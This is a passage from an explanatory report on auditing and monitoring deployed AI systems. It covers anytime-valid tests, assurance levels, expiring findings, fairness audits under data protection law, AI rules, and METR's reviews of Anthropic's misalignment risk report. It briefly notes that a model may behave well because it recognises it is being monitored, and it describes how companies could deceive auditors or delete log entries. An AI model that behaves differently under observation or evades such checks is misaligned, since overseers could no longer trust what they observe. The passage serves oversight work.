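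Luck and colleagues probably give the best reply, although they were not answering this critique. They found a false assumption in existing schemes, wrote the missing requirement into a formal definition of security, and proved that a new protocol meets it. A mathematical definition makes an assumption visible, so critics can attack it and engineers can repair it, while the assumptions behind an ordinary auditor's opinion are often much harder to find. A regulator that rejected proofs would also have to rely on the company's word about which model is running, and the company would still have to translate "safe" into something measurable.

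This reply works for requirements that people can state precisely, such as accuracy on new cases from a known population. It does not work for deciding what "workable" means in the poison-gas rule, or which patients' questions an assessor should have included. The critique is therefore strongest against broad labels such as "verified fair" or "verified safe", and weakest against the narrow statement that the weights with this root produced this answer. A regulator could allow companies to advertise only the narrow statement, and require them to print next to it what the assessor tested and left out.

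## Monitoring after release and findings that expire

A proof or an attestation can show the hospital that version 3.2 of the patient assistant is still running, but not that its advice is still good. Someone has to keep checking the answers for as long as the assistant is in use, a practice known as *continuous verification*. Vadlamani and colleagues treat this as a statistical problem in which the auditor repeatedly estimates the risk that a changing system is breaking a stated requirement.

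### From a patient's question to a decision

Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers a week. A continuous scheme could work as follows:

1. The company's software logs every question and answer, along with the versions of the model, filter and standing instructions that produced it.
2. An automatic screen, usually another language model, flags answers that look wrong or dangerous.
3. Nurses read the flagged answers and a random selection of the unflagged ones.
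4. Patients and staff report incidents, including harm that appears only after the conversation.
5. The hospital compares the results with thresholds that it set in advance.
6. If the results cross a threshold, a named person must suspend the assistant, restrict it to safer topics or order a reassessment.

The random selection in step 3 is needed to find out what the screen misses, even though nearly every answer in it will be fine. Suppose the screen flags 2,000 answers, and the nurses judge 150 of them faulty. They also read 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged answers and find two more faulty ones. At that rate, the unflagged answers contain about 196 faulty ones, which brings the total to about 346, compared with the 150 a hospital would have counted by reading only the flagged answers. The screen therefore caught about 43 per cent of the faulty answers.

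An estimate based on two cases is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the missed answers runs from about 24 to 700, so the screen's sensitivity could be from 18 to 86 per cent. After ten weeks with the same results, the range would narrow to between 33 and 56 per cent. The random review also helps to explain changes in the number of flagged answers. If that number halves, either the assistant has improved or the screen has become worse at recognising faults, and the hospital cannot tell which from the flagged answers alone.

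Incident reports can reveal errors that no reader of the log would notice, such as sensible advice that was wrong for one patient's condition. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often errors occur. A participant in the workshops behind NIST's monitoring report by Rao and colleagues warned that people ignore automatic feedback requests unless they are unhappy.

Someone needs to be responsible for the last step and have a quick remedy available. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that providers have to correct a deployed system too quickly to retrain the whole model. The hospital would probably have to switch off a topic or go back to an earlier version.

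### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose the hospital's threshold is a rate of 1 per cent faulty answers. An ordinary statistical test designed to have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm does so only if the hospital chooses the sample size beforehand and looks at the result once. If the hospital repeats the test as answers accumulate and acts on the first alarming result, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. With equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent after five looks, 19 per cent after ten and 32 per cent after fifty. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm would be certain if the looks continued for ever.

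A stricter threshold solves this if the hospital knows how many times it will look, but monitoring has no planned end. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its false alarm rate within the set limit no matter how often the hospital looks or when it stops.

### A bet against the assistant

Such a test can take the form of a bet. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the assistant's failure rate is 5 per cent, against the claim that it is no more than 1 per cent. For each randomly chosen answer, the stake is multiplied by the probability of the result at 5 per cent divided by its probability at 1 per cent:

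faulty answer: 0.05/0.01 = 5

sound answer: 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96

If the true rate is 1 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96, which is 1. The bet is then fair, and no rule about when to stop can make it profitable on average. If the stake had more than a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, an auditor could make a profit on average by stopping there. So the chance is at most 5 per cent, and an auditor who raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. For any other false alarm rate α, the alarm level is 1/α.

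Three faulty answers in 47 cases are just enough, since

5³ × 0.96⁴⁴ ≈ 20

Two faulty answers would be enough to raise the alarm within the first seven cases, and four would be enough within the first 87. Because the bet can be checked at any time, it is less sensitive than an ordinary test planned for a single check. If that check came after 35 cases, the ordinary test would raise the alarm at two faulty answers, while the bet would need three.

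This simple bet can miss an assistant that breaks the limit, because the stake tends to grow only if the true failure rate is above about 2.5 per cent. An assistant that fails 2 per cent of the time has twice the permitted failure rate, but the auditor may never raise the alarm. The problem gets worse if the nurses miss faulty answers. If they recognise only half of them, a true rate of 5 per cent looks like 2.5 per cent, and the stake stops growing. Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem of low failure rates by letting the auditor revise the suspected rate as results come in. The bet stays fair as long as the auditor chooses each new rate before seeing the next answer.

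A long good record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 sound answers, the stake has shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁸. If the company then releases a version that fails 5 per cent of the time, the auditor will need more than 1,000 further cases on average to raise the alarm, whereas a fresh bet would need fewer than 120. The auditor can reduce this delay by dividing the original stake among many bets with different starting dates. A bet that starts shortly before the bad release will have lost little by then, though it begins with only part of the original stake. Because the parts add up to 1, the false alarm rate stays at or below 5 per cent.

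### Letting the auditor choose where to look

Zhou and colleagues designed their tests for auditors who choose each case based on earlier results. A nurse who finds one bad answer about insulin, for example, might look at more insulin questions. Cases chosen this way cannot show the average failure rate, so the auditor instead tests whether the system falls below a required standard for any group that makes up at least, say, 5 per cent of cases.

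An alarm means that a failing group exists, apart from the 5 per cent risk of error. Zhou and colleagues define a pass through a second bet, against the claim that the auditor's search will find a failing group within a budget of m cases. They prove that before the m-th case, no anytime-valid test can declare a pass more often than its own error rate allows, because the auditor might still find the group later. A pass therefore has to wait for the whole budget, while an alarm can come after a handful of cases. Even then, a pass shows only that this auditor's search failed. Concluding that no failing group exists requires knowing that the search would eventually have found any that did.

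In one experiment, researchers simulated a system that did badly on chemistry questions from a science benchmark. Automated auditors that learned from each result detected the weakness more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan, which frequently passed the faulty system. The paper reports that auditors can sometimes reach a conclusion from as few as 20 cases. But 20 is optimistic for an auditor that has to search for the weakness, because in this experiment an auditor that already knew where it was needed 15 to 25.

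The second experiment was closer to the hospital's problem. A language model had extracted facts about patients' lives from 81 clinical notes, in 28 categories such as housing and substance use. It agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across categories. The required standard was 83 per cent, so the model passed overall but failed in some categories. The learning auditor could not see the categories, but it gradually came to concentrate on the weak ones. All the auditors were computer programs, so it is not yet known how well the method suits nurses who follow their own hunches.

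### Four levels of assurance

Testing a model's answers cannot show whether its developer is training an undisclosed model or ignoring its own safety rules. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to describe how much an audit of a leading AI company could have discovered. Their dates and costs for these levels are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What the audit can still miss | Feasible | Cost |
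|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
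| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

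AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and the projected dates for reaching them depend on large investments starting soon. This matters most with a provider that tries to deceive its auditors, because an AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-funded company that uses every opportunity to cheat.

The levels also differ in how much checking continues between reports. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to decide how often to check something by how fast it changes. Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year is enough. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Automated monitoring has to cover what can change overnight, such as the system's configuration and how people use it. For the patient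 assistant, this could mean an annual review of the company's incident procedures, new safety tests for version 3.3 and an hourly check for changes in the model.

### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to be suspended or downgraded automatically, pending review, when any of its validity conditions undergoes a material change. The hospital's four-year certificate, by contrast, stays valid until someone acts. But nobody has agreed which changes are material. If every small update counts, people will soon learn to ignore the suspensions.

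*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a more selective rule. Each piece of evidence records the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and the components it depends on, so a change cancels only the evidence that relied on the changed component. Suppose the hospital has found that patients understand the assistant's answers and that staff respond to urgent messages within an hour. The first finding depends on the model and the second on the staff rota, so a new model cancels only the first.

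A third finding, that the filter blocks dangerous doses, is less clear. If the assessor listed only the filter as a dependency, this finding would not expire when the model changed, even though the new model might phrase dangerous advice in a way the filter does not recognise. Srivastava's rule works only if the assessor lists the right dependencies, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

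The hospital also has to learn when something has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications are built on models owned by another company, which may update them without notice. The organisation responsible for the application therefore cannot freeze the version an assessor approved. A contract can require the company to announce its updates, and change-detection tests can detect some that it does not announce.

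An expiry date limits the damage from changes that nobody notices. If, to take a made-up figure, there is a 2 per cent chance each week of an unnoticed change that makes a finding false, the chance that the finding still holds is 80 per cent after 11 weeks and 35 per cent after a year. A hospital that wants to be at least 80 per cent sure should then let the finding expire after 11 weeks. A real hospital would have to estimate the weekly chance from the company's past updates.

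### Obstacles that practitioners report

Rao and colleagues compiled the practical difficulties of monitoring from 87 papers and from three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten US federal agencies. They distinguish six things to monitor: whether the system still works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society.

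Many of the difficulties affect the hospital's scheme. The logs may be scattered across several companies' computers. The screen needs correct answers for comparison, but these often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist. Human reviewers struggle to keep up when a service grows quickly. People may not know where to report an incident, and each public incident database uses its own criteria. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being monitored.

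Participants also said that customers have to be willing to pay for monitoring, and that companies have little reason to publish information that makes them look bad. One described waiting months for approval of a study with human subjects, by which time the technology may have changed.

The report records what practitioners said, so it does not show how common each obstacle is or which would be easiest to remove. But how people interact with AI systems took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers may be neglecting a problem that practitioners encounter.

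The privacy problem is harder to solve with money. To measure what the screen misses, the hospital's nurses have to read 1,000 unflagged conversations a week, or 52,000 a year. Removing names helps, but Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can still identify a person. More detail helps the reviewers judge an answer but also reveals more about the patient.

### Measuring fairness without seeing anyone's data

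To check whether its software treats ethnic groups equally, a recruitment platform needs to know applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law forbids it to process this data unless an exception such as consent applies, and applicants can rarely consent freely because they may fear they won't get the job if they refuse. The AI Act allows providers to use such data to correct bias during development. According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026), the Act requires monitoring after release but does not give the same permission for it. For some questions, cryptography can reduce this conflict between monitoring and data protection.

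He and colleagues designed a system for this situation with InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform. It uses *multiparty computation*, in which several organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their data:

1. After learning the outcome of an application, the candidate may give their ethnicity to an independent organisation, which encodes it as a number, say 2.
2. The organisation's software draws a random number, say 7,341. It sends 7,343 to the platform, keeps −7,341 and deletes the original answer. The two shares add up to 2, but neither reveals it alone.
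3. The platform and the organisation run a joint calculation on their shares, which produces only group totals, such as the share of each ethnic group that employers invited to an interview.

If a candidate declines to answer, the software creates shares of a dummy value, so the platform cannot tell who took part.

InfoJobs ran a demonstration on 1,778,532 real applications from 687,638 candidates between January and June 2024. The process took about 46 minutes, which is fast enough for a daily check. But the company filled the role of the independent organisation itself, and it used only age and gender, which candidates had already given the platform. The demonstration therefore shows that the calculation works at full scale, but not that an outside organisation would run it reliably or that applicants would trust that organisation with their ethnicity. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits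 Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) investigates which versions of such a system people would accept.

Voluntary answers can also mislead. Suppose employers invite 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. If 40 per cent of both invited and rejected men share their data, but 60 per cent of invited women and only 20 per cent of rejected women do, the data will show an invitation rate of 40 per cent for men and 56 per cent for women. Women's 10-point disadvantage would then look like a 16-point advantage. Asking applicants after the decision protects them from pressure but may make this bias worse. He and colleagues propose statistical corrections and acknowledge that how the outcome affects people's willingness to share is an open question.

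The guarantee also assumes that the two organisations follow the protocol and do not combine their shares. The dashboard worked, but the company could not use it as an automatic alarm because nobody could say which gap should count as legally suspicious. Multiparty computation would help count the patient assistant's errors by patient group, but a nurse would still have to read an answer to decide whether it was an error.

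### What the rules require between audits

Current rules differ in whether they require monitoring, outside audits or both.

| Rule | Duty between audits | Outside audit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life; report serious incidents | Only where the conformity assessment needs one | Law; high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 |
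| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Keep a published safety framework up to date; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Not required, though companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Law since January 2026 |
| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring software | None comparable | A bias audit no more than a year old | Law; enforced since July 2023 |
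| White House accord | Internal controls, and a team that checks them | Yes | Voluntary |

The monitoring duty in Article 72 of the AI Act is the broadest of these. It requires providers to gather data actively and systematically, including from the organisations that use their systems. But He and colleagues point out that it does not yet specify how. A provider could apparently comply without reviewing any unflagged cases, and so never learn how much its screen misses.

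California's law applies to the largest developers of advanced models and focuses on catastrophic risks. New York State's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under both laws, reporting depends on the company noticing the incident.

New York City's law shows how a duty to audit can fail even when the audit is simple. It requires employers to publish the results of their bias audits, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found only 18 published audits. The law covers only software that plays a large enough part in an employment decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law or was exempt from it.

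President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team confirm that this monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it, and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

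On 3 December each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

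The auditors may start a month before the minimum standards exist. The accord provides for controls, checks on the controls and somebody to receive the results, but the power to act on those results stays inside the company. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring does not work, the accord relies on that company's own board to fix it.

### What METR could establish at Anthropic

Recent work by METR, the outside organisation that examined Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, shows roughly what an outside auditor can currently achieve. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report concluding that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report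 and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also believed its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

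The reviewers had little access, but their review is useful because it explains when Anthropic's finding of low risk expires, which Anthropic's report alone does not. If the models were safe mainly because they could not do enough harm, the finding no longer holds once Anthropic builds a sufficiently capable one, even if its safeguards get no worse. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, though, the review falls short even of AAL-1, because the reviewers did not test any model themselves.

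METR's access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

In November METR published two reports based on greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its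 main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers.

The redactions may well be justified, but they leave readers less to check for themselves. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

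*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

The critical reviews that followed in October and November are some evidence that these ties do not dictate METR's conclusions. The objection about authority remains, because METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed but cannot make Anthropic suspend a model, and it has access only while Anthropic agrees.

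### Who keeps the logs and who pays the auditor

An auditor with generous access still depends on records the company keeps. These can be incomplete even when the company is honest. For example, Anthropic missed some transcripts in its first search for incidents.

The hospital can test the company's log by sending 50 ordinary questions and checking that they all appear in it. If the log randomly omits 5 per cent of conversations, the hospital has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But a dishonest company would delete the dangerous answers and keep the ordinary ones. To catch this, the hospital has to keep its own copy of every answer and compare a random selection with the log. A regulator has no such copy of the public's conversations. It could require the company to publish a hash of each day's log, which would reveal later deletions but not conversations left out from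 the start.

Even complete logs are of little use if the auditor is afraid of losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want to ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but do not think that is enough. They also suggest waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, public disclosure of financial ties, and an oversight body that can inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. For AAL-3, they require that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit.

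Another common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, often to 10 or 15 per cent. This would be hard to apply because so few companies build the most advanced AI. If one firm audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees and had no other clients, each would provide 17 per cent of its income. The firm would need other clients, or the limit would have to be higher.

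A public body could instead collect a fee from every AI company and assign the auditors itself. Companies could then no longer replace a strict auditor, though the law would have to require them to give the assigned auditor access. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the accord, each company is to hire its own auditor by the same date.
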